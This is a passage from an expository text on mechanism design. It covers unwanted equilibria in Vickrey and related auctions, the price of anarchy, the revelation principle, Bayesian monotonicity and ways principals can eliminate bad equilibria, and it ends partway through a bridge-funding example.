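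Both strategies are weakly dominated. Bidder 1 could lose money if bidder 2 bids more than her value, and bidder 2 could miss a bargain if bidder 1 bids less than his value. Neither bid occurs in equilibrium, so neither bidder is worse off for using a dominated strategy.

### All the equilibria, and what a reserve price does

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, found all the equilibria for three or more bidders with independent private values. Each equilibrium has a threshold, and bidders with values above it bid truthfully. A bidder with a value below it bids 0, except for one particular bidder, the "high bidder", who bids the threshold. A threshold of 0 gives truthful bidding. At the other extreme, the high bidder always bids at least the highest possible value and everyone else always bids 0.

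With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, truthful bidding gives expected revenue of 0.5, and the winner's expected value is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 lowers these only slightly, to about 0.47 and 0.73, because the item goes to the wrong bidder only if all three values are below the threshold, and the threshold sometimes raises the price that another bidder pays. With a threshold of 0.9, revenue falls to about 0.17 and the winner's expected value to 0.59.

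An auction with two bidders has even more equilibria. For example, both may bid truthfully except when their values are between 0.4 and 0.6, when bidder 1 bids 0.6 and bidder 2 bids 0.4. Neither ever bids strictly between these numbers, so neither loses anything by misreporting a value in that range. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006) explain in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* why this fails with a third bidder. If her value is 0.5, she wants to bid more than 0.4, in case bidder 1's value is low and she only has to beat bidder 2. She doesn't want to bid 0.6, because she might win at that price. She therefore bids inside the gap, and bidder 1 now has a reason not to overbid, since her bid could be the price bidder 1 pays. Only a gap that starts at 0 is possible with a third bidder. The high bidder then never bids below the top of the gap, so a third bidder with a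 lower value can't profit from winning and may as well bid 0.

A reserve price, which is a minimum that any winner must pay, starts the same kind of chain reaction. If the reserve is 0.01, a high bidder whose value is below 0.01 no longer wants to win, so she stays out. The others then have a chance of winning at a low price, so they bid above the reserve whenever their values exceed it. Those bids become possible prices for everyone else, which closes the gap. Blume and Heidhues proved that with three or more bidders, any effective reserve price leaves a single equilibrium, in which bidders bid truthfully if their values exceed the reserve and otherwise don't compete. When three bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.01 removes all the other equilibria and leaves the item unsold in only one in a million auctions.

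This gives a seller a reason to expect truthful bidding without assuming that bidders are cautious. But it requires a third bidder, because the two-bidder equilibrium with a gap between 0.4 and 0.6 survives a reserve of 0.01.

*All equilibria of the multi-unit Vickrey auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) extended the result to several identical units, for bidders who value each additional unit no more than the one before. Bidders submit a separate bid for each unit, and the highest bids win. A bidder who wins k units pays her rivals' k highest losing bids, so her own bids again don't set her price. Equilibria with a threshold still exist, but the threshold must be the same for every unit, and there is only one high bidder.

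In the other equilibria, the number of bids at or above the highest possible value equals the number of units, and all remaining bids are 0. Suppose three bidders compete for two units, and nobody values a unit at more than 1. Bidders 1 and 2 each bid 1 for a first unit and 0 for a second, while bidder 3 bids 0 for both. Bidders 1 and 2 each get a unit free, and anyone who wanted to win another would have to pay 1 for it. A positive reserve price again eliminates every equilibrium except truthful bidding.

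All of these are ex post equilibria, so uncertainty about values does not eliminate them. But the threshold equilibria depend on the high bidder taking part. If she stays away, the bidders who planned to bid 0 have a reason to bid their values.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the best possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. In an auction, welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for what they win. Payments don't count because they only move money from bidders to the seller. With private information, both welfare figures are expected values. A price of anarchy of 1 means every equilibrium is efficient, and 2 means the worst equilibrium achieves half of the best possible welfare.

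In a second-price auction, the ratio of optimal welfare to equilibrium welfare has no upper limit. Suppose one bidder values a painting at 1, another values it at 1,000, and both know this. It is an equilibrium for the first to bid 1,001 and the second to bid 0. The first bidder then wins, so welfare is 1 instead of 1,000. Raising the second bidder's value, and the first bidder's bid with it, makes the ratio arbitrarily large.

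The same problem affects the generalized second-price auction, which search engines use to sell advertising. Advertisers bid per click. The highest bidder gets the slot that attracts the most clicks, the second-highest gets the next slot, and so on. For every click, each advertiser pays the bid just below its own. Search engines also weight the bids by how likely users are to click each advertisement, but the argument is easier to follow without these weights.

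Truthful bidding is not weakly dominant here. Suppose an advertiser values a click at 10, her two rivals bid 9 and 1, and the top two slots attract 100 and 90 clicks. A truthful bid wins the top slot at 9 per click, for a profit of 100. If she bids 5, she gets the second slot at 1 per click, for a profit of 810.

But bidding above one's value is weakly dominated. An advertiser who does so pays more for each click than it is worth to her if the next-highest bid is above her value. Otherwise, a truthful bid would have won the same slot at the same price. In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) therefore assume that advertisers never overbid. They point out that some such assumption is necessary because the single-item auction is a special case of the generalized second price auction.

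A short argument shows how much the assumption achieves when everyone knows everyone's values and nobody randomises. Suppose Ann is in a slot with α clicks, but the efficient arrangement would put her in a higher slot with β clicks, which Bob now occupies. Ann could take Bob's slot by slightly outbidding him, and would then pay his bid for each click. If Bob doesn't overbid, that is at most his value v_B, so her profit would be at least β(v_A − v_B). Her current profit is at most αv_A. In equilibrium she doesn't want to move, so αv_A ≥ β(v_A − v_B), or

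αv_A + βv_B ≥ βv_A.

Ann and Bob's combined value from their current slots is therefore at least what Ann would get from her efficient one. If an advertiser already has her efficient slot or a better one, her current value alone is at least her value from the efficient slot. Adding these inequalities for all advertisers counts each advertiser's current value at most twice, so the best possible welfare is at most twice the equilibrium welfare, and the price of anarchy is at most 2. Without the assumption, Bob could bid far above his value, and the argument would fail at that step.

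Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 1.282 when values are known and advertisers do not randomise their bids, so equilibria lose no more than 22 per cent of welfare. An example with three advertisers reaches 1.259. With private information, the price of anarchy is at most 2.927, however many advertisers there are and even if their values are correlated. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had put these two bounds at 1.618 and 8.

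They also prove a bound of 2.310 for advertisers with fixed values who learn from repeated auctions to do at least as well as any single fixed bid would have done. In the long run, their bids form a coarse correlated equilibrium, a possibly coordinated pattern of bids in which no advertiser would gain by switching to one fixed bid. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, proved that 2.310 is exact for these equilibria when the no-overbidding assumption has to hold only on average. If advertisers have budgets, and their values count only up to those budgets, the exact figure is 2.582.

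### When excluding dominated bids lowers welfare

Excluding weakly dominated bids can also remove the best equilibrium. In a uniform-price auction of identical units, every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit. Markakis and Telelis (2012) note in *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* that overbidding for any unit is weakly dominated, and so is misreporting one's value for the first unit.

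Suppose there are two units. Bidder 1 values each at 10, while bidder 2 values one unit at 6 and has no use for a second. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 bids 10 for each unit, bidder 2 bids 0, and bidder 1 gets both units free. Welfare is 20, the highest possible, but bidder 2's bid is weakly dominated. If he bids 6 instead, bidder 1 can win both units for 12, for a profit of 8. She does better by bidding for only one unit, which she gets free, for a profit of 10. Bidder 2 then gets the other unit, and welfare falls to 16.

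Markakis and Telelis bound this kind of loss. If additional units are never worth more than earlier ones, every undominated equilibrium without randomisation or private information achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible welfare. For equilibria with private information and k units, they show that the price of anarchy is at most 4 − 2/k.

### Undominated overbidding

The link between avoiding dominated bids and not overbidding no longer holds when a seller auctions several different items at once, each in its own second-price auction. In *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) give an example with n items and n bidders, each of whom wants only one item. Bidder n values any of the first n − 1 items at 1 and has no use for item n. Each other bidder i values either item i or item n at 1 − ε, for a small ε > 0.

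Bidder n bids 1 for each of the first n − 1 items. Every other bidder bids 0 for their own item and 1 − ε for item n. Bidder n wins n − 1 items at a price of 0, although she can use only one, and one of the others wins item n. Welfare is 1 + (1 − ε), or just under 2. The best allocation gives every bidder an item they want, for a total of 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ε), or nearly n. With ten bidders and ε = 0.01, welfare is 1.99 instead of 9.91.

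This is an equilibrium. Bidder n already gets the most she can and pays nothing. Any other bidder would have to pay 1 to win their own item, which is more than it is worth to them, or at least 1 − ε to win item n, which leaves no profit.

Bidder n's strategy is also undominated. If she lowered her bid for item 3 to 0.9, she would lose the only item she could have won at a profit when rivals bid 0.95 for item 3 and 2 for everything else. If she raised it to 1.1, she would win at a loss when rivals bid 1.05 for item 3 and 2 for everything else. The same reasoning applies to each of her bids. The other bidders' strategies are undominated too, because someone who bids for both item i and item n may pay for two items when they need only one, so bidding 0 for item i is sometimes better.

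With a single item, an overbid matters only when the price exceeds the bidder's value, so it can only hurt her. With several items, each of bidder n's bids is reasonable on its own, but together they total n − 1 for a set worth 1 to her. She risks paying for several items to improve her chances of getting one. No-overbidding rules out this risk, but excluding weakly dominated bids allows it as long as it sometimes benefits her.

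Overbidding in this sense can even be a bidder's only best response. In another example from Feldman and colleagues, a bidder wants only one of two items, and either is worth 1 to him. His rival bids 0.9 for one item and 1.1 for the other, and either item is equally likely to get the higher bid. If he bids 0.95 for both, he always wins exactly one and pays 0.9. His bids add up to 1.9 for a pair worth 1 to him, which violates the strict version of no-overbidding. If he bid for only one item, he would win half as often.

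Feldman and colleagues prove a constant bound by directly assuming that bidders don't overbid. Their bidders have independent values and never value a set of items at more than the sum of its parts. Let W be equilibrium welfare and W* the best possible welfare. The first step is to show that the bidders' combined profit is at least W*/2 minus the sum of the winning bids. The second step is that profit can't exceed W and, without overbidding, the sum of the winning bids can't either. Therefore W ≥ W*/2 − W, so W is at least a quarter of W*. The second step fails in the ten-bidder example because the winning bids there add up to 9.99.

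Another way to exclude the example is to forbid bids that are too low. Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, assume that nobody bids less for an item than it would add to the value of the items she already wins. They argue that this fits experiments in which people tend to bid above their values but not below. The losing bidders in the example would then have to bid 1 − ε for their own items, and bidder n could no longer win them all for free. For bidders who want only one item each, this condition limits the price of anarchy to 2, and adding no-overbidding lowers the limit to 1.5. Both conditions are stronger than excluding weakly dominated strategies, so a principal who relies on these bounds has to assume more about bidders than caution.

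### Interdependent values

With interdependent values, truthful bidding is no longer weakly dominant even for a single item. Suppose two bidders have types s and t between 0 and 1. The item is worth 2s + t to bidder 1 and 2t + s to bidder 2, so it is worth more to the bidder with the higher type. The second-price auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium in which each bidder bids three times their own type. This bid equals what the item would be worth to them if the other bidder had the same type. Bidder 1 wins when t is below s and pays 3t, which is less than 2s + t.

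Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that such auctions also have inefficient ex post equilibria in undominated bids. In this example, let both bidders follow the efficient strategy except when their types are between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range bidder 1 bids s + 1.2 and bidder 2 bids t + 0.8, so bidder 1 wins whenever both types are in the range. She pays t + 0.8, which is at most her value, 2s + t, because s is at least 0.4. Bidder 2 would have to pay s + 1.2 to win, which is at least his value, 2t + s, because t is at most 0.6. Neither regrets their bid, but when both types are in the range and t is higher than s, bidder 1 wins the item even though bidder 2 values it more.

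Chung and Ely's solution is to repeatedly delete strategies that are ex post weakly dominated. A strategy is ex post weakly dominated if some alternative is at least as good for every profile of types, whatever the other bidders do, and strictly better in at least one case. The deletions therefore don't depend on bidders' beliefs about each other's types.

In the example, the item is worth between 2s and 2s + 1 to a bidder of type s. If s is below 0.25, the item is always worth less than 1.5, so a bid slightly below 1.5 is better than a bid of 1.5. If s is above 0.75, the item is always worth more than 1.5, so a slightly higher bid is better. After the first round, a bid of 1.5 therefore remains only for types between 0.25 and 0.75.

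In the second round, a bidder of type s who wins at a price of 1.5 can infer that her rival's type is between 0.25 and 0.75. The item is then worth between 2s + 0.25 and 2s + 0.75 to her, so by the same reasoning only types between 0.375 and 0.625 can still bid 1.5. Each further round halves the range until only type 0.5 can bid 1.5, as in the efficient equilibrium. Every other bid narrows to a single type in the same way.

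Chung and Ely prove that this works for two bidders and any number of identical items under a single-crossing condition. For one item, the condition is that as a bidder's type rises, her value can overtake her rival's but not fall behind it again. An efficient ex post equilibrium essentially requires this condition anyway. They also prove that the order of deletion doesn't matter, provided nobody postpones a possible deletion forever.

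The result depends on the later rounds, which are harder to justify than the first. Caution justifies the first round, and Takuro Yamashita's work on optimal auctions assumes only this caution. But the inefficient bids above survive the first round, and if the range of types is narrow enough, such bids survive any given number of rounds.

More bidders make the condition stricter. Suppose each of n bidders values the item at a times her own type plus the sum of the others' types. Chung and Ely study the generalized Vickrey auction, in which bidders report their types and the item goes to the bidder who values it most according to the reports. The winner pays what the item would be worth to her if her type were just high enough to win. This auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium if a is at least 1. With three or more bidders, repeated deletion selects that equilibrium only if a is greater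 than n − 1, which means that a bidder's own type matters more to her value than all the others' combined. In the two-bidder example, each round halved the range because a was 2. With n bidders, each round multiplies the remaining uncertainty by roughly (n − 1)/a, so the uncertainty shrinks only if a exceeds n − 1.

When a is smaller, no direct mechanism can achieve efficiency through repeated deletion, but another kind of mechanism might. For most solution concepts, the revelation principle guarantees that a direct mechanism can achieve whatever any other mechanism can. Chung and Ely show by example that the principle fails for repeated deletion. Their example has two agents with two types each, A and B. No direct mechanism gives the principal the outcome she wants, but she can get it by adding a third message, C, for each agent. In the first round, C weakly dominates lying for both types.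 Once the lies are deleted, C is weakly dominated, so the second round deletes it and leaves only truthful reports.

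## Why a mechanism can have equilibria its principal does not want

The revelation principle holds for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, though not for repeated deletion. Take any mechanism with outcome function g, and let σ be one of its equilibria, so that the outcome for types t is x(t) = g(σ(t)). By the principle, truth-telling is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism that applies x to the agents' reports. Any rule that arises in an equilibrium of some mechanism is therefore incentive compatible.

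To prove this, suppose that everyone else reports truthfully in the direct mechanism, and that an agent of type tᵢ reports tᵢ′. The outcome is g(σᵢ(tᵢ′), σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)). She could get the same outcome in the original mechanism by sending the message that σ prescribes for type tᵢ′. Since σ is an equilibrium, sending that message would not make her better off, so the false report doesn't either.

The revelation principle lets the principal look for the best allocation rule subject to one inequality for each type and each possible lie, instead of searching through every conceivable mechanism. But these inequalities assume that everyone else is truthful, so they don't restrict which report is best for an agent when others lie. The three-voter ballot satisfies them, and everyone always voting b is still an equilibrium. A direct mechanism also leaves out any messages that no type sent in the original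 equilibrium, and those messages may have ruled out other equilibria.

A mechanism partially implements a rule if at least one of its equilibria gives the outcomes the principal wants. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to do so. The revelation principle is a result about partial implementation.

### Managers who both claim high costs

Agents may even prefer the unwanted equilibrium. *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984) studies a principal who employs two risk-averse managers. Each privately knows whether their production costs are low or high, and the costs are positively correlated. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) describes the principal's best incentive-compatible contract. A manager who reports low costs gets a fixed payment. A manager who reports high costs gets less if the other reports low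 costs. Because costs are correlated, this penalty falls more often on liars than on honest managers.

Suppose each manager thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other has the same costs. The utilities below are invented and already subtract the effort of production.

| Manager | Other reports low | Other reports high | Expected if the other is truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs, reports low | 2 | 2 | 2 |
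| Low costs, reports high | 1 | 6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 |
| High costs, reports high | −4 | 1 | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0 |

If a high-cost manager would lose by reporting low costs, truth-telling is an equilibrium. But the managers also have an equilibrium in which both always report high costs. A low-cost manager then gets 6 instead of 2, and a high-cost manager gets 1 instead of 0. Since both managers prefer this equilibrium whatever their costs, the principal has little reason to expect the truthful one.

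Demski and Sappington solved this problem by making truth-telling a dominant strategy for one manager, so that the other's best response is also to tell the truth. This lowers the principal's profit. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, avoided the loss by giving the managers additional output levels to choose from.

Glover gives a similar mechanism, in which manager A may produce a fraction s of the output meant for high-cost managers. Apart from an adjustment for effort, choosing this option amounts to betting that manager B is lying. With the probabilities above, A gains 0.2s units of utility if B reports high costs and loses 0.8 if B reports low costs. If B is truthful, a high-cost A expects to lose 0.16(1 − s). If B always reports high costs, A gains 0.2s, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both managers to always report high costs.

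The weakness is that A has no best bet, because a fraction of 0.99 is better than 0.9, 0.999 is better still, and a fraction of 1 is no bet at all. Glover prefers to offer a single intermediate output, which a low-cost manager likes better than claiming to have high costs, but a high-cost manager does not. The principal can then get as close as she likes to her profit under the best contract, and two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies are enough to predict what the managers do.

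### A bad equilibrium that refinements cannot remove

Excluding weakly dominated strategies does not always remove the unwanted equilibria of a direct mechanism. In an example by Palfrey and Srivastava, two agents divide a stock of two goods. Agent 1 has two equally likely types, t₁ and t₁′, and agent 2 has only one type, t₂. The principal wants division c if agent 1 has type t₁ and division d if he has type t₁′. Type t₁ prefers c, type t₁′ is indifferent between the two, and agent 2 prefers d.

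In the direct mechanism, only agent 1 has a choice. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, but so is always reporting t₁, which leaves agent 2 with c every time. Type t₁′ gets the same utility from either report, so he has no reason to deviate, and neither report is weakly dominated for him. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't rule out the second equilibrium either, since it would have to rely on mistakes by agent 2, who has only one possible report.

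Palfrey and Srivastava give agent 2 a second message, N, which reverses the effect of agent 1's report.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 2 sends t₂ | Agent 2 sends N |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | c | d |
| t₁′ | d | c |

If agent 1 always reports t₁, agent 2 does better by sending N and getting d. Type t₁ then wants to report t₁′ to get c back, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists. Two pure-strategy equilibria remain, and both give the principal what she wants. In one, agent 1 reports truthfully and agent 2 sends t₂. In the other, agent 1 always misreports and agent 2 sends N.

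The solution is less secure if agents may randomise. When agent 1 is truthful, each of agent 1's reports is equally likely, so agent 2 gets c half the time whichever message she sends. She might therefore send N with probability 0.1. Agent 1 would still have no reason to lie, and the outcome would be wrong one time in ten.

### Equilibria that survive in other mechanisms

In some problems, an unwanted equilibrium of the direct mechanism reappears in a class of other mechanisms. Repullo (1985) proved this in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* using an abstract example. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) turns the example into a story about a principal and two workers. Each worker is a beginner or an expert. The principal wants to pay experts a high salary and beginners a low one. She also wants an expert to do the delicate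 task and a beginner the routine one, with workers of equal skill sharing both tasks. She asks the workers for their types and assigns jobs accordingly. The workers' payoffs are as follows.

| Worker's type and report | Other reports beginner | Other reports expert |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner reports beginner | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner reports expert | 2 | 4 |
| Expert reports beginner | 1 | 0 |
| Expert reports expert | 2 | 4 |

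Truth-telling is a dominant strategy for both types. But a beginner gets the same payoff from either report, so always claiming to be an expert is also a dominant strategy, and there is a second equilibrium in which both workers do this. Each worker then gets 4, whereas under truth-telling a worker gets only 2 if the other is a beginner.

Suppose the principal uses another mechanism, in which each type has a dominant message σᵢ(tᵢ) and these messages give the outcomes she wants. By Repullo's theorem, every equilibrium outcome of the direct mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of this one. To see why, let each worker send the message meant for the type he claimed to be in the direct mechanism, so that a beginner who claimed to be an expert sends the expert's message. In the direct mechanism, the beginner did at least as well by claiming to be an expert as by telling the truth. The expert's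 message is therefore at least as good for him as his own dominant message, and no other message can be better than his dominant one.

Brown and colleagues extend the result from dominant strategies to ex post equilibria. A principal who wants her mechanism to work whatever agents believe about each other must therefore accept that the workers' preferred equilibrium also exists. Repullo concluded that dominant strategies alone do not solve the implementation problem, because agents may not play them when other equilibria exist.

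Adding a message can still change which equilibria are undominated. Brown and colleagues let workers decline to answer. If one worker declines, the principal treats that worker as the opposite type from the one the other reports, and if both decline, she treats both as beginners. When the other worker declines, a beginner gets 4 by telling the truth and 2 by claiming to be an expert. Claiming to be an expert is now weakly dominated for a beginner. The workers' preferred equilibrium still exists, but truth-telling is the only undominated one.

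### Bayesian monotonicity

Repullo's theorem leaves open whether a mechanism without dominant strategies could do better. To do better, it would need to give some agent a message that is worth sending when others deceive but not when they are truthful. Palfrey and Srivastava express this as a condition on the allocation rule.

A deception α specifies, for each type tᵢ, the type αᵢ(tᵢ) that the agent pretends to be. For example, when everyone always votes b, all voters are acting as type t_b. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium σ that gives the rule x. If the agents follow σ as though their types were α(t), the outcome is x(α(t)). If this differs from x(t) for some t, full implementation requires that this behavior not be an equilibrium, so some type tᵢ of some agent must gain by sending a different message m.

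Let y(t₋ᵢ) be the outcome if she sends m and the others follow σ truthfully. When the others deceive, sending m must make her better off:

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), tᵢ) > Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(x(α(t)), tᵢ).

But σ must remain an equilibrium, so no type sᵢ of the same agent may gain from m when the others are truthful:

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | sᵢ) · uᵢ(x(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ), sᵢ) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | sᵢ) · uᵢ(y(t₋ᵢ), sᵢ) for every sᵢ.

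The rule x satisfies Bayesian monotonicity if, for every deception that changes the outcome, some agent, type and y meet both requirements. The argument applies to any mechanism, so no mechanism can fully implement a rule that fails this condition. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, note that Matthew Jackson found a version of the condition that is also sufficient for full implementation when combined with incentive compatibility and some further assumptions.

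In the three-voter game, adding a message can remove the equilibrium in which everyone always votes a, while keeping the truthful one. Suppose one voter can send a message that makes b win if the other two vote alike and a win if they split. If the others always vote a and she prefers b, sending it gives her a utility of 1 instead of 0. If the others vote truthfully, she has no reason to send it. When she prefers b, she gets 0.68 from the message and 0.96 from voting b. When she prefers a, she gets 0.32 from the message and 0.36 from voting a.

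No message can break the equilibrium in which everyone always votes b without also breaking the truthful one. Only a voter who prefers a could gain by deviating from always voting b, so the message would have to make a win when the other two voters act as type t_b does. In the truthful equilibrium, both of the others have type t_b with probability 0.64. The message would therefore give her an expected payoff of at least 0.64 there, while voting a gives her only 0.36, so she would send the message in that equilibrium too. The same argument works whenever q, the probability that a voter prefers b, satisfies q² > 1 − q².

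Majority rule is efficient and makes truthful voting a dominant strategy, yet it fails Bayesian monotonicity. Palfrey and Srivastava responded by adding extra messages and excluding weakly dominated strategies, and they proved that this combination is enough to eliminate the unwanted equilibria under private values.

### What lotteries can do

The impossibility result assumes that the mechanism always chooses a or b outright and that voters don't randomise. If the principal can use lotteries and accept a small chance of error, she doesn't need an extra message. Suppose that with probability 0.01 she draws one ballot at random and follows it, and otherwise she counts the votes as usual. Every vote now has a chance of deciding the result, so voting for one's favourite is strictly better whatever the others do, and truthful voting is the only equilibrium. The drawn ballot goes against the majority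 with probability 0.16, so the wrong option wins with probability 0.0016.

Economists call this virtual implementation because the equilibrium outcomes only approximate the rule. According to Artemov and colleagues, it requires a much weaker condition than Bayesian monotonicity, and every incentive-compatible rule satisfies that condition in most environments.

In the three-voter game, a lottery can remove the bad equilibria without any error, as long as nobody chooses the lottery in equilibrium. Suppose voter 1 has a third message, which replaces the vote count with a lottery. Option a wins the lottery with probability 0.3, plus 0.01 for each of the other two voters who votes a. If voter 1 ever sends this message, the other two strictly prefer to vote truthfully, because each of their votes changes the probability that a wins. But then voter 1's favourite wins the lottery with probability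 only 0.304 if she prefers a and 0.696 if she prefers b, compared with 0.36 and 0.96 if she votes for it. She therefore never sends the message in equilibrium.

This leaves the three equilibria of the ordinary ballot as candidates, and the lottery eliminates all of them except truthful voting. If everyone always votes b, voter 1 can get 0.3 instead of 0 when she prefers a. If everyone always votes a, she can get 0.68 instead of 0 when she prefers b. The obstacle in Palfrey and Srivastava's example is therefore that there are multiple equilibria and the principal can't offer anything between a and b.

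### The revelation principle as optimism

A principal who uses the revelation principle to choose a mechanism implicitly assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in all environments only under this assumption. In Whitmeyer's model, a principal reduces the set of expected payoffs that a mechanism could give her in equilibrium to one number. The number must lie between the worst payoff and the best and vary continuously with the set, so it could be the worst payoff, for example, or the average of the worst and the best. She can restrict attention to truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment if and only if the number is always the best payoff.

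The "if" part is the classical principle. Proving the converse requires an environment where an indirect mechanism does better than the direct one for any other kind of principal. Suppose two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome of the direct mechanism is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The principal gets 10 if both tell the truth, 6 if both lie, and 4 if only one lies. Truth-telling and lying are both equilibria. In every other equilibrium, each agent lies half the time on average, which gives the principal 10/4 + 6/4 + 4/2 = 6. A principal who gives any weight to the equilibria other than truth-telling therefore values this mechanism at less than 10.

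Now add a message C for each agent, with the following payoffs to the agent who chooses the row.

| | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Send C | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

C strictly dominates lying. Once lies are eliminated, telling the truth strictly dominates C, so the only equilibrium is truthful and the principal gets 10 for certain. No direct mechanism can guarantee this, because to earn 10 the principal needs a different outcome for each pair of types, which takes all the available reports and leaves none to serve as C. Whitmeyer shows that the conclusion still holds if we consider only environments with private values and independent types.

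The principle requires even stronger assumptions when the principal is unsure which prior the agents share. If at least two agents have at least two types each, she can rely on the principle in every environment only if she knows the prior exactly, because the agents know the prior but don't report it in an ordinary direct mechanism. If they report the prior as well as their types, optimism about equilibria is again enough for her to rely on it.

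### Side bets that make truth the only equilibrium

If the principal can use money freely, she doesn't have to hope that agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. Whitmeyer assumes private values, independent types, and agents whose utility is their utility from the outcome minus what they pay. Under these assumptions, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful and which gives the principal a payoff as close as she likes to the original. Agents who were willing to take part in the original mechanism are also willing to take part in the new one.

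The construction adds bets between agents about each other's reports. In the three-voter game, one bet is enough. Let Bᵢ be 1 if voter i votes b and 0 if she votes a. Voter 2 pays voter 1

K · (B₁ − 0.8) · (B₂ − 0.8),

where K is a positive stake, and voter 1 pays voter 2 if the amount is negative. With a stake of 100, voter 2 pays 4 if both vote b and 64 if both vote a, and she receives 16 if they vote differently.

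If voter 2 is truthful, B₂ averages 0.8, so voter 1 expects to break even however she votes. The same is true for voter 2 if voter 1 is truthful. Truthful voting therefore remains an equilibrium with the bet. But if everyone always votes b, voter 2 pays 4 every time. She would receive 16 if she voted a instead, and b would still win.

More generally, if voter 2 votes b more than 80 per cent of the time, the bet gives voter 1 a reason to vote b. But if voter 1 also votes b more than 80 per cent of the time, the bet gives voter 2 a reason to vote a. In equilibrium, both must vote b exactly 80 per cent of the time, which makes the bet neutral for both. Since their votes vary independently, every voter has some chance of being decisive, so all three strictly prefer to vote truthfully. This works for any positive stake.

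In other mechanisms, a lie may also bring an agent a better outcome, so the stakes may have to be large. Whitmeyer pairs up the reports of different agents and attaches a bet to each pair. As the stakes grow, they outweigh anything an agent could gain through the outcome, and all agents except possibly one must send each report about as often as they would if they were truthful. The remaining agent's best report is then the truth, and so is everyone else's. This last step requires truth-telling to be strictly better than lying when the others are truthful. If it is only equally good, the principal first mixes in, with a small probability, a mechanism in which truth-telling is strictly dominant, which causes the small difference in her payoff.

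The bets cost agents nothing on average, but agents must pay when they lose. Large bets are unattractive to risk-averse agents and impossible for those with little money. Such bets also require the principal to know the probabilities accurately. Demski and Sappington's managers are risk-averse and have correlated costs, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Agents who dislike lying

Many unwanted equilibria rely on agents lying when they individually gain nothing from it. If voters had even a slight preference for honesty, and voted by reporting which option they favoured, everyone always voting b would no longer be an equilibrium. A voter who preferred a would say so, because her answer wouldn't change the result.

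Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, use a slight preference for honesty to obtain information that two agents share and the principal lacks. The principal asks both agents to report the information. The outcome depends only on agent 1's report, and agent 1 pays a fine if the reports differ. Agent 2's report doesn't affect her own material payoff, so her preference for honesty makes telling the truth strictly dominant. If the fine is large enough, agent 1 then tells the truth to match her report, and nobody pays the fine in equilibrium.

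Without the preference for honesty, this would be impossible in the example, because neither agent's preferences depend on the information. However, the principal must be able to punish agent 1 without affecting agent 2. Both agents must also know the same facts, so the principal cannot use one voter's report to check another's private preference.

Brown and colleagues tested a more direct appeal to honesty with 159 participants at Texas A&M University, using the game with beginners and experts. Two thirds of them played workers, whose types changed from round to round. The rest played the principal's side, made no choices, and earned more when the workers' actions revealed their types. In some sessions, workers chose between neutral labels such as "Option A". In others, they had to type a statement such as "I am an expert". Some sessions of each kind also offered the third option, which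 makes claiming to be an expert weakly dominated for beginners.

With neutral labels and two options, beginners chose the truthful action 20 per cent of the time. When they had to type a statement about themselves, the rate rose to 65 per cent. Adding the third option but keeping the neutral labels raised it only to 27 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 51 per cent. The typed statements alone raised the principal's average payoff from $3.27 to about $4.17.

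The weak effect of the third option is consistent with participants being rational. Claiming to be an expert cost a beginner money only if the other worker chose the third option, which happened less than 5 per cent of the time. The expected loss was between 5 and 9 cents, while two beginners who claimed to be experts each earned $2 more than if both had told the truth.

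## Making one outcome unique by excluding weakly dominated strategies

A direct mechanism can have a bad equilibrium even if the rule is incentive compatible and nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose three residents are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 12, and each independently values it at 10 or 0 with equal probability. The principal wants to build the bridge if at least two residents value it, and to split the cost equally among those who do. She asks each resident whether they value it and applies this rule to the answers.

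If the others are truthful, a resident who values the bridge and says so gets 10 − 4 = 6 when both others value it, 10 − 6 = 4 when exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. Her expected utility is 6/4 + 4/2 = 3.5. If she denies valuing it, she gets a free bridge when both others value it and nothing otherwise, so her expected utility is 10/4 = 2.5. A resident who doesn't value the bridge can only lose by claiming to. The rule is therefore incentive compatible.

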